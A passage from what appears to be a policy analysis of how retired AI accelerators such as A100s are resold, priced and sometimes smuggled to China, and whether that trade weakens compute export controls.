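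Cao and colleagues say their V100 cluster suits inference and not training, partly because its links are slow. They also point out that one failed device can force a long run to go back to its last saved state. But they didn't try to train anything, and both problems depend on scale. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020, and Meta's Llama 3 run lost little time to frequent stoppages. Used chips would stop more often, which calls for spares and frequent saving but doesn't rule out a run of this size.

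Work on older accelerators also takes longer because they lack some number formats. The V100 lacks bfloat16, the 16-bit format most developers now use, which covers a very wide range of magnitudes. The V100's own 16-bit format covers a narrower range, so tiny corrections during training can round to zero unless the software scales them up first. The A100 has bfloat16, so a team could use most published methods on it, but would have to convert 8-bit methods and would get no speedup from them.

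Building the power supply is a bigger obstacle than paying for the electricity. With cooling, the 9,600 A100s would need about 9 megawatts, far more than an ordinary office building can supply. The electricity for 100 days would cost $1.2 million at the Chinese price or $2.7 million at the American one. The GPUs alone would cost between $18 million and $56 million, depending on memory size, at the used prices that Cao and colleagues found.

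Skilled people may be scarcer than any of this. The calculation assumes 40% utilization and a run that works the first time, and only an experienced team is likely to manage either. The team would also need computing power for experiments before the main run.

The recent shift toward reinforcement learning in training makes old chips more useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In much of this stage, the model generates many attempts at a problem and the software rewards the good ones. Generating attempts is inference, so separate groups of chips can do it with little traffic between them.

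The second stage of training can add a lot of capability. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 140. A group with old chips could download an existing model and spend its whole budget on the second stage, although each long attempt would take a long time on slow V100s.

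### Better algorithms on the same chips

Ten to the 25 operations buy a better model every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple formula:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power, fₕ converts money into operations, fₐ converts operations into model performance, and p is that performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. Someone who already owns a stock of A100s can run a fixed number of operations, so they gain only from improvements in fₐ.

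Improvements in hardware and algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can reach it. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, the two together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which also helps the leaders. Pilz and colleagues conclude that abilities spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

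Researchers disagree about how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold by scoring many models on one scale of ability. Models trained with a fixed amount of computing power gained 0.297 points a year on that scale, and each 2.7-fold increase in computing power added 0.168 points, so a year of better algorithms was worth exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times as much computing power.

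The figure of six is probably too high an estimate of how fast the best methods improve. The data include a few models, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers used a lot of computing power for the results they got. When more efficient models later matched those results, progress looked faster than it was.

How soon 9,600 A100s could train a model as good as Grok 4 depends on how fast the compute requirement falls. Grok 4 took about 50 times as many operations as these chips can do in 100 days. If we count from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a 100-day run would be enough by early 2031 if the requirement halves each year, by early 2029 if it falls threefold each year, and by autumn 2027 if it falls sixfold. Anthropic's disclosure fits the faster rates better, because the company beat earlier records with less than a fifth of Grok 4's operations. But the two companies also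 differ in skill, so the passage of time may not explain the whole reduction.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a single rate of algorithmic progress applies to everyone. Its experiments found that the largest gains came from methods that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models today. For runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, total algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold, less than the progress in hardware. A single A100 could finish a run that small in under two minutes, so the finding doesn't mean that the owner of 9,600 A100s has missed out so far. But that owner would gain little from a future method that only helps at 10²⁷ operations.

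The A100s keep falling further behind the leading developers, however fast algorithms improve. Their 100-day run would use about 40% of the computing power used to train GPT-4 and 2% of that used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If everyone has the same algorithms, the gap in training compute between a fixed stock of chips and the leaders therefore also grows about fivefold a year, even as the models those chips can train improve. The stock's share of the world's AI computing power shrinks more slowly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, so each year the share falls to a bit under a third of the previous year's.

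However, not all developers have the same algorithms. When the research group METR examined how quickly Anthropic was developing its models, Anthropic removed the details of what caused the speedup from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing them would risk giving others a roadmap. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A group with old chips and only public methods might need several times more than 10²⁶ operations to match this year's Claude models.

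But secrets spread through departing staff, published hints and the models themselves. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. They benefit partly by learning which efficiency improvements have worked, so they can get more out of the same chips without running the failed experiments themselves.

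Running models is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. This is partly because small models can now do what only large ones used to. Old chips can run these improved models, because a better 8-billion-parameter model takes up no more memory than the 2024 Llama of the same size.

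How much an accelerator's age matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better chip adds almost nothing. An old accelerator stays good enough for that task as long as it works. In direct competition, such as trading, a small lead can be very valuable and an old chip may be worthless.

Pilz and colleagues also expect the biggest spenders to reach dangerous abilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. The leaders' better models could help with the defence. In cybersecurity, for example, a stronger model might find and fix a flaw before a weaker one can exploit it. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attacking could be much easier than defending. There, what a group can do with its A100s matters more than how far it is behind the leaders.

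## Where retired accelerators go

An owner who no longer needs an accelerator for its original purpose can move it to less demanding work, sell it or destroy it. If the owner defaults on a loan, the lender may take it. Only sales and seizures put a working chip on the secondary market.

Few GPUs have got that far yet. Linda Li, chief strategy officer of Li-Tong Group, a Hong Kong company that owns the disposal firm Re-Teck, told Resource Recycling (2026) to expect the first real wave of retired GPU servers between 2026 and 2029. She reasoned that the largest operators replace most servers every three to five years and that GPU purchases rose sharply between 2022 and 2024. In June 2026 Resource Recycling still described the wave as something to prepare for. Many owners kept their A100s and H100s running this year, so it may well come towards the end of Li's range.

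### Easier work for the same owner

According to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a typical A100 trained the largest models in 2021 and 2022, served models to users in 2023 and 2024, and now runs batch jobs and other low-priority work. Barkr sells lenders insured valuations of GPUs, so it has an interest in GPUs staying useful for longer, but the big owners give similar accounts. Amazon's cloud chief claims that the company has never retired an A100 server, and according to Rajgopal, Meta never sells its chips.

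Amazon retired some servers and network equipment early at the end of 2024. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose whether the equipment included GPUs or whether any of it was resold. Large owners generally announce their purchases but say very little about the equipment they get rid of.

### Disposal firms and shredders

Owners who want to get rid of equipment usually hire an IT asset disposition firm to remove it from the data centre, deal with any stored data and find a use for the hardware. Traditionally, these firms wiped or shredded whatever held data, then sorted the rest for resale, recycling or spare parts. Sean Magann of Sims Lifecycle Services, one of the larger firms, told iMasons (2026), an industry association, that Sims now sends much of the material back to data centres. SK Tes' *AI Is Accelerating Data Center Refresh Cycles.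 ITAD Must Keep Pace* (2026) lists GPUs among the equipment that data centres are replacing faster and in larger volumes.

From there, hardware often passes through brokers, who match sellers with buyers, or refurbishers, who test and repair it before selling it on. Some refurbishers offer warranties. IntuitionLabs found that ServerMonkey covers most servers for one year and Alta Technologies offers up to three years of cover, but neither company lets the buyer transfer the warranty. If the buyer resells a chip, its next owner therefore has no warranty and depends on independent repair.

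The original owner decides how much to destroy. Iron Mountain's chief executive, William Meaney, told investors that some customers want more equipment destroyed and others more reused, according to Resource Recycling (2025). Owners usually shred equipment to protect customers' data, but that is a weak reason to shred an accelerator, because its main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Most of the data that remains is on the server's drives, so a firm can shred those and sell the GPUs. Standardized wiping is also becoming more common. A survey by Sage Sustainable Electronics found that use of NIST 800-88, an American standard for erasing data, rose from 34% to 52% in a year.

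The number of accelerators that are shredded is unknown. Iron Mountain estimated the potential market for clearing out data centres at $8 billion, but that figure covers all kinds of equipment.

### When a lender takes the chips

Lenders could seize chips mainly from neoclouds, which borrow heavily against their GPUs. Barkr traces the practice to a $2.3 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in 2023, secured by its H100s. Such loans usually last three to five years, with large early repayments so that the debt shrinks faster than the chips' value.

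A lender that took over a fleet would have good reason to leave it in place. Barkr values a server in a working data centre with secure power well above the same server in a warehouse, because power is hard to get. The lender would probably look for another company to run the whole site before unplugging anything. If it did sell the hardware separately, it would do better to sell complete servers, because servers with eight GPUs sold about four times as fast as single cards in Barkr's early sales data. No large forced sale has tested this yet.

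### Why used TPUs are so rare

Google's TPUs rarely reach the secondary market because Google has kept nearly all of them. Its cloud customers rent time on TPUs and have no chips to sell afterwards. Google also still runs TPUs that are seven and eight years old, so it has few to sell.

Almost all the used accelerators sold in the next few years will be Nvidia GPUs. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, who could later resell them, but if those chips stay in use for five or six years, few would come up for sale before the early 2030s. A used TPU would also be harder to sell than a used GPU, because it relies on Google's software and on the special links that join TPUs into large groups, while thousands of companies already have programs and staff for Nvidia's chips. Google could restrict resale in its contracts too.

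### A marketplace for used GPUs

In July 2026, Compute Exchange, a New York company that helps customers find accelerators to rent, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs. A buyer submits a request, and the company finds a supplier and helps with shipping and payment. It also offers a test of each GPU's condition before the sale.

Compute Exchange (2026) reported requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, mostly H100s and A100s, from cloud providers, AI start-ups and other companies. It published no figure for completed sales. Making a request is free, and a buyer looking for 10,000 GPUs may well ask several brokers at once, so the requests are better evidence of interest than of sales.

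Carmen Li, who runs Compute Exchange, also founded the price-tracking firm Silicon Data. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) names the trader Don Wilson and the investor Suna Said as the marketplace's co-founders. Lenders and insurers need to know what a used GPU would sell for, so a market like this is useful to them.

A competitor, Nodestream (2026), followed in August. It lists GPUs from the A100 to the B300 with their price, quantity and location, and checks the identity of every supplier and buyer. It advertises these checks as an advantage over ordinary brokers, who it says have no quick way to do them. Nodestream may be exaggerating, since it wants the brokers' business.

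Some of the accelerators sold through these venues were never retired. Barkr found that Blackwell chips first reached the secondary market in quantity in early 2026, mostly from cancelled orders and short leases that changed hands. In December 2025, a Reddit user offered three H100s, still in their boxes, for $18,000 each. The number of accelerators on the secondary market is therefore a poor measure of how many have been retired.

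### 9,600 A100s on eBay

In late October 2026, Core 4 Solutions, a reseller in Minnesota, listed 300 racks of used equipment on eBay for $59.7 million or best offer. The racks held 9,600 A100s with 40 GB of memory each, equivalent to about 3,000 H100s. Each rack had four servers with eight A100s each, plus three smaller machines to manage them. According to Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100*, every server also had eight 200-gigabit network cards, one for each GPU, which a buyer would need for large-scale training.

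Core 4 said the racks came from a hyperscale cloud and still worked, according to Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán*. Core 4 didn't name the cloud. On 28 October it closed the listing, saying the goods were no longer available. Mint found no confirmation of a sale. The racks may have gone to a private buyer, or the original owner may have changed its mind.

The asking price works out to about $6,200 per GPU, including the rest of the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* roughly valued the A100s at $24 million, or $2,500 each, the processors at $3 million and the server memory at $1.1 million. Racks, power supplies and network cards account for some of the remaining $31.6 million. The rest would be a premium for 9,600 matching GPUs already installed in servers, which buyers may not have been willing to pay.

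Core 4 has also advertised a smaller cluster, the *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster*, for $2.6 million, or about $10,800 per GPU. Its A100s have twice the memory, and the price includes network switches, liquid cooling and a one-year warranty.

The eBay listing is good evidence that a hyperscaler has retired thousands of A100s and released them in working order. But it is only one listing, and other hyperscalers could have privately sold many more chips or almost none.

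### What a used accelerator costs

Most public prices for used accelerators are asking prices, and hardly any come from confirmed sales. IntuitionLabs couldn't get eBay's record of completed sales. The table also draws on Hashrate Index, which warns that private deals can be much cheaper than public listings.

| Chip | Price per GPU | Date | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $60 | March 2026 | Bulk purchase | Cao and colleagues |
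| V100, 32 GB | $530–$1,200 | 2026 | Forum posts | IntuitionLabs |
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900 | March 2026 | eBay listings | Cao and colleagues |
| A100, 40 GB, on a board of eight | $1,800 | Early 2026 | eBay listing | Hashrate Index |
| A100, 40 GB, refurbished | $7,800 | Early 2026 | Reseller's asking price | Hashrate Index |
| A100, 80 GB | $5,800 | March 2026 | Used price | Cao and colleagues |
| A100, 80 GB | $7,000–$9,500 | Autumn 2026 | Marketplace estimate | Compute Exchange |
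| H100 | $18,500 | March 2026 | Used price | Cao and colleagues |
| H100 | $16,000–$27,000 | Autumn 2026 | Marketplace estimate | Compute Exchange |
| H100 | $25,000–$30,000 | April 2026 | Valuation firm's estimate | Barkr |

A 40 GB A100 cost from $1,800 to $7,800 in the same few months, partly because it comes in two forms. One is a card that fits an ordinary server. The other, called SXM, is a bare module that needs a special Nvidia board. One Reddit commenter put the SXM version's price as low as $2,500 because most people "can't do anything with them". Anyone who already has the right servers can therefore buy A100s cheaply.

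Memory also affects resale prices. The 32 GB V100 has the same arithmetic units as the 16 GB version but costs around ten times as much, although some of that gap comes from the difference between cards and modules. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reported in October that 32 GB V100s had begun selling at a markup of about $200. Barkr finds that resale prices generally follow memory capacity more closely than arithmetic speed, which makes sense if most buyers want to run large models.

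Barkr's estimates are higher than nearly everyone else's. It values A100s of unspecified size at $10,000 to $15,000, although Cao and colleagues could buy the 80 GB version for $5,800. Complete servers and warranties might explain part of the difference. Harrison, in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, values an H100 at only $15,000 to $20,000. She works for a disposal firm that wants owners to sell soon, and Barkr's customers are lenders who would like the chips to hold their value.

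### A formula for falling prices

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to the used prices they collected for the 16 GB V100 and the 40 GB A100:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since launch, and τ is the age at which the price has dropped to 37% of P₀. If the exponent β were 1, the price would fall by the same percentage every month. When β is above 1, that percentage increases with age.

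For the V100, P₀ is $10,000, τ is 48.3 months and β is 2.43. For the A100, they are $12,000, 61.7 months and 4.66. Both curves fit the collected prices almost perfectly, and Cao and colleagues conclude that GPUs lose value faster as they age.

The next table compares the formula with other prices, including what the team paid for its own V100s.

| Chip and date | Formula | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
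| V100, May 2024 | $720 | $215, paid by the team |
| V100, July 2024 | $600 | $170, paid by the team |
| V100, March 2026 | $65 | $60, bulk price |
| A100, March 2026 | $2,000 | $1,900, eBay listings |
| A100, August 2026 | $1,000 | $2,000–$4,000, reported by a Reddit user |
| A100, October 2026 | $720 | $2,500, implied by Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| A100, March 2028 | $10 | |

The formula matches the price in March 2026, the last month it was fitted to, but is inaccurate for other dates. In 2024 the team paid less than a third of the formula's price for a V100. The team was buying in bulk, and the formula may be based on retail listings for earlier years and a bulk price for 2026. If so, that difference alone would make prices appear to fall faster than they did. Between May 2024 and March 2026 the bulk price fell roughly fourfold, while the formula gives an elevenfold drop.

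The curve is also of almost no use for estimating prices in the first few years. With the A100's numbers, it puts the price after one year at more than 99.9% of the launch price, while Barkr estimates that GPUs lose 30% to 40% of their list price in the first year and then level off for two to four years. Cao and colleagues had no bulk prices from when hyperscalers were still using the chips, so their curve joins the launch price to prices from several years later.

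For the A100, the formula errs in the other direction, giving prices that are too low. Its price for October 2026 is about $720, but Tom's Hardware estimated that the GPUs in Core 4's racks were worth more than three times that. The estimate is rough and nobody confirmed a sale at that price, but the August figure also suggests that the formula's price is too low. The formula gives a price of $10 for an A100 by March 2028, but the much weaker V100 still cost $60 at the same age.

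The formula goes wrong because age is its only input. Buyers care about what the chip can earn and what the alternatives cost, and both changed in 2026. At the lowest A100 rent given earlier, with customers paying for 70% of the hours, an A100 bought for $720 would earn back its price in a little over three months. Anyone with a free server slot and spare electricity would pay more than that, and competition between these buyers keeps the price up. The alternatives had also become expensive and slow to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports prices of up to $6.5 million for a rack of GB300s and $7.8 million for a rack of Rubin chips, with long waiting lists for both.

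Scarcity also reduces the number of used chips for sale, since owners who can't get replacements keep the chips they have. The V100's price fell after several rounds of retirement had put large numbers on the market, and by the end of that decline Nvidia's new software no longer supported it. The A100 has so far avoided both a large supply of used chips and the loss of support in new software.

A shortage of data-centre space and power lowers the price of loose chips, though it can make working clusters expensive. An SXM module earns nothing without a server and a power connection, which helps explain why some A100s sell for less than a year's net rent.

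The effect of scarcity is much stronger for newer chips. *NVIDIA B200: valore residuo al 158% del prezzo di lancio* reports that, according to Silicon Data, a used B200 was worth 158% of its launch price in September 2026. Silicon Data also says that A100s and H100s are worth far more than three- to five-year depreciation schedules imply. But even a five-year schedule now values an A100 bought in 2020 at zero, so any resale price would exceed it.

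Barkr argues that resale prices are largely independent of rents. Its index of used GPU prices reached a record in March 2026, 18% above its July 2024 level, although H100 rents had fallen by more than 60% from their peak. Over a shorter period, the two look more closely linked. The index hit a low in December 2025, two months after one-year H100 rents did, and made its largest monthly gain in March, when those rents had recovered strongly. If rents fell again, used prices would probably follow, and the formula's prediction for 2028 might look less implausible.

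### New chips diverted to China

Chinese buyers have paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for smuggled accelerators, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling. People often confuse evidence about these chips with evidence about used ones. In Epoch's study, for example, "resale" means the sale of smuggled chips inside China, and most of those chips were new.

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two attempts to count the same chips, one as they leave the legal market and one as they go on sale in China.

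Epoch's first count starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted. Epoch lowers this figure to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It guesses that the known cases make up about a quarter of the total, but considers anything from a tenth to four-fifths possible. Its middle estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

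For the second count, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Sales per seller are much less certain, so Epoch uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass these sellers, it gets 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The two counts agree reasonably well, but each depends on a number that nobody knows. The detection rate alone could change the first count eightfold. Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the alleged diversions. One is the prosecution of several Supermicro employees. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported some 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia didn't find when it counted the company's equipment. The allegations against Megaspeed remain unproven, and the missing GPUs may not have gone to China.

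C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions. It reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS 2026). It also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other countries between 2023 and 2025. These totals are tiny compared with Epoch's estimate, but C4ADS treats them as minimums because it counted only chips that public records mention by name.

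### Used chips already in China

China has a large stock of older accelerators that were bought legally. Chinese companies could buy the A100 for more than two years before the United States restricted it in October 2022, and until late 2023 they could buy the A800 and H800, slightly weaker versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China. Used chips on sale in China may therefore have been in the country since they were new.

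Some Chinese data centres have sold their cards. In spring 2025, TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reported that operators were removing these cards, a version of a gaming GPU made for China, from their racks and selling them for roughly $2,700 to $5,500 each. The data centres needed to rent out at least 70% of their capacity to break even, and many had rented out less than 20%. Selling the cards brought in money sooner than renting them out for years would.

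The used A100s and H100s that Chinese firms were rebuilding for inference that August are harder to trace. Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, attributed the demand to Beijing discouraging H20 purchases, but did not report how many chips were involved or where they came from. They could have been legal imports from before the ban, smuggled chips that had been resold, or retired chips from abroad.

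The repair trade provides a little more evidence. Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repair advanced Nvidia GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*. One handles up to 500 GPUs a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 for each. Another repairs about 200 Nvidia products a month and charges around a tenth of their retail price. Typical jobs include replacing fans and finding faults in circuit boards and memory. Some firms have built server rooms to test the repaired GPUs.

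Together the two firms could repair about 8,400 GPUs a year. If 1% to 9% of chips need a repair each year, as the earlier failure data suggest, that would correspond to between 93,000 and 840,000 GPUs in use. This range is consistent with a fleet in the hundreds of thousands, but it is too wide to check Epoch's estimate, and some of the repaired GPUs may be models that were never restricted.

Repair prices are also indirect evidence of what the chips are worth there. A $2,000 repair makes sense if a working 40 GB A100 costs $4,500, the price one American seller was asking in April 2025. It makes little sense at the $1,900 that Cao and colleagues found on eBay less than a year later, so either Chinese buyers pay considerably more or the shops now work mainly on 80 GB A100s and H100s.

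### Retired chips arriving from abroad

There is very little direct evidence of the resale leak. None of the cases above clearly involves a chip that a foreign data centre had retired. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) identifies resale by companies outside China as a gap in the controls, but none of its examples traces a chip back to a data centre that had retired it.

Several known purchases could have involved retired chips. US prosecutors told a Florida court that 400 A100s went to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Harbin Institute of Technology, which does military research, bought a Supermicro server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. C4ADS lists four A100s that went to a state research institute. The A100 was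 about five years old by then, so some of these chips may well have been second-hand. They could also have been unsold stock, and the published accounts do not establish which.

In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed a larger collection of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The records involved 374 companies, and the purchases included A100s and H100s. Records like these could reveal a trade in retired chips if they listed serial numbers or dates of manufacture. A model name alone doesn't show whether an A100 came from a refurbisher in Minnesota or had sat in a warehouse since 2022.

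The 56 chips that C4ADS counted cost about $30,000 each on average, far more than any used A100 in the table above. Most were therefore probably newer models, unless the prices included servers or a large markup, so the prices are only weak evidence of which models they were.

Epoch's figures also allow a rough upper limit on smuggled used A100s. Epoch assumes that about 83% of the 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s. If all the rest, some 29,000 chips, were A100s from retired foreign servers, they would add up to about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of the computing power smuggled that year. For 2025, Epoch assumes a roughly even split between Hopper and Blackwell chips, which leaves an even smaller possible share for A100s. Used H100s could raise the total, but few owners were retiring them in either year.

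The only cross-border trade in old GPUs that appears in the price data runs from China to the United States. In August 2026 a forum user told American hobbyists that Chinese suppliers would sell them 32 GB V100s for about $530, including delivery and duties. China evidently has more V100s than its own buyers want at that price.

This evidence doesn't show that the resale leak is negligible or will remain so. Investigators tend to find big orders of new servers, because manufacturers track those and prosecutors can follow the money. Someone who bought 50 used A100s from a broker would be much harder to notice. More importantly, almost all of the evidence dates from before hyperscalers began to retire A100s in bulk. Core 4's racks alone held more than 20 times as many A100s as all the cases in Epoch's list of alleged diversions combined.

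## How much retired accelerators could weaken compute controls

The argument that resale will undermine compute controls has five premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Owners retire accelerators that still work.
2. They sell those accelerators instead of keeping or destroying them.
3. Buyers whom the controls target obtain a meaningful share.
4. That share lets them do something the controls exist to prevent.
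5. No easier route already supplies the same computing power.

The argument also needs a reason why anyone would pay well for a chip that its owner no longer finds worth running.

### Why an old chip can be worth more to a restricted buyer

An owner usually gives up a working A100 because a new chip would earn more from the same electricity. A buyer in China can't get the new chip for anywhere near the normal price. A server with eight B300s, a top Blackwell chip, cost about $1 million in China in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. One trader put the price at $2 million in September, according to The Insider's *WP*. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reported that sellers in a Shenzhen electronics market were asking $3 million to $3.4 million in November. A similar server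 costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States.

Old chips have also become more expensive in China. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan in 2026. If each server holds eight chips, the higher price is roughly $10,700 per chip.

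The next table repeats the earlier replacement test at Chinese prices. It keeps the same rents and running costs, because the Financial Times found that rents inside China now match or exceed American ones. It spreads the A100's price over three years and the new chip's over five.

| Chip bought in China | Rent per kW per hour | Running cost | Purchase cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used A100, 600,000 yuan per server | $1.63 | $0.50 | $0.51 | $0.62 |
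| New Blackwell chip at twice the US price | $2.67 | $0.50 | $1.13 | $1.04 |
| New Blackwell chip at five times the US price | $2.67 | $0.50 | $2.83 | −$0.66 |

At April's prices, a Chinese buyer with limited electrical power should still have bought the new chip. At November's prices, the new chip loses money while the six-year-old one is profitable. The two are equally good buys when the new chip costs about 2.7 times its American price. The inputs are rough and come from different months, but a fivefold markup is far enough above that point that even sizeable errors would not change which chip is the better buy.

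Cheap electricity does little to lower the cost of using old chips. Paying the Chinese industrial price for power instead of the American one saves only about $0.05 an hour on an A100 that rents for $1.30. Such small savings lend little support to Jensen Huang's argument, reported by Semafor, that China's abundant green energy lets its AI firms get by with more, less efficient chips. A spare grid connection is worth more, because a buyer with idle power gives up nothing by running an old chip.

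Some buyers also face little competition. A cloud company whose tokens cost three times as much as its rivals' will lose its customers, but a military institute that wants one particular model can accept that cost because it doesn't have to compete for customers.

Kshirsagar (Princeton CITP) objects that the potential buyers of used H100s are largely the same companies as the potential sellers, because the chips are useless without power, cooling, networking and people who can run them. This is a good objection for the open market, where anyone with a suitable building can also order new chips, but a weaker one for China, where in 2025 many data centres stood mostly empty and new chips were restricted.

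### Do owners retire and sell working chips?

Owners can resell their old accelerators, as the 9,600 working A100s on eBay showed, but in 2026 most had little reason to. Amazon's cloud chief said in February that its A100s were completely sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee said that the company's prices for the A100's generation rose during 2025, while its H100-generation prices stayed within about 10% of their level at the start of the year, according to PC Gamer.

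High demand only delays retirement. Operators will eventually replace every A100 with something better, and the failure records suggest that most will still work when that happens. The delay does make the leak smaller, because a chip sold at nine years old improves a buyer's relative position less than the same chip sold at five.

The A100 generation, now approaching retirement, is also small. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* tracks 460,904 installed H100s and close relatives but only 41,208 A100s. The A100 count is clearly incomplete, since GPT-4's reported training cluster and the eBay racks together would make up 84% of it. But if the ratio is roughly right, the H100 generation has about 35 times as much computing power. A small trade in used A100s today is therefore a poor guide to the size of the trade in used H100s around 2030.

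The supply of used chips depends on very few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta own about a third and seem to sell hardly any of their old chips, so a large part of the world's stock may never be resold.

Hashrate Index nevertheless describes hyperscalers as the main suppliers of used GPUs and names Amazon among them, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it has never retired an A100 server. Concentration also makes the supply unpredictable. If one of the five sold off its H100s, it could put more computing power on the market in one quarter than all known sales have so far.

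### Do restricted buyers get them?

The most direct evidence is Li's DigiTimes report, *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban*, which was the source of the August 2025 news that Chinese firms were rebuilding used A100s and H100s. It cites industry sources who described a surge of second-hand AI training systems into China from overseas, including large volumes of retired high-end equipment. This fits the premise, but the sources are anonymous, and neither customs data nor a court case has confirmed a flow on that scale.

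The price of an A100 server in China tripled within months, which is a reason to doubt that foreign A100s kept arriving in large numbers. Tom's Hardware attributes the rise to an American crackdown on smuggling and to Chinese customs blocking chips that the US government had approved. The trade in used chips evidently could not make up for the lost supply.

The same price rise makes smuggling old servers more attractive. Core 4's asking price worked out to about $50,000 for eight A100s and their share of the other equipment, while a server in China cost about $86,000 at the peak. Buyers would probably have paid Core 4 less than it asked, which would widen the margin.

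A100s appear to be among the chips smuggled to China. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers, some with A100s, went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about their users. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that would need authorization over a mobile network, uses the case to show that American controls govern sales but don't verify where chips end up. Its account of the indictment doesn't establish whether the A100s were new or second-hand.

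Used chips are probably harder to trace than new ones. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, when a server with 72 Blackwell chips turned up in Shanghai, its manufacturer, Gigabyte, matched the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. That customer was the obvious first one to question. For an eight-year-old server, the same search might lead to a cloud company that lawfully sold it to a broker three owners ago.

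Smuggling of new chips gives a benchmark for the share of retired chips that might leak. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. The world added roughly 14.7 million that year, so about 3% leaked. The share of retired chips could be higher, because manufacturers pay less attention to second sales, or lower, because many owners never sell. The calculations below use 10%, a deliberately high figure that favors the argument that resale weakens controls.

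### A simple model of retirements

Suppose the world adds A units of computing power this year, and that yearly additions grow by a factor G. Last year it added A/G, the year before A/G², and so on. If every chip retires after L years, the stock consists of the last L years of additions:

stock = A × (1 − G^−L) / (1 − 1/G)

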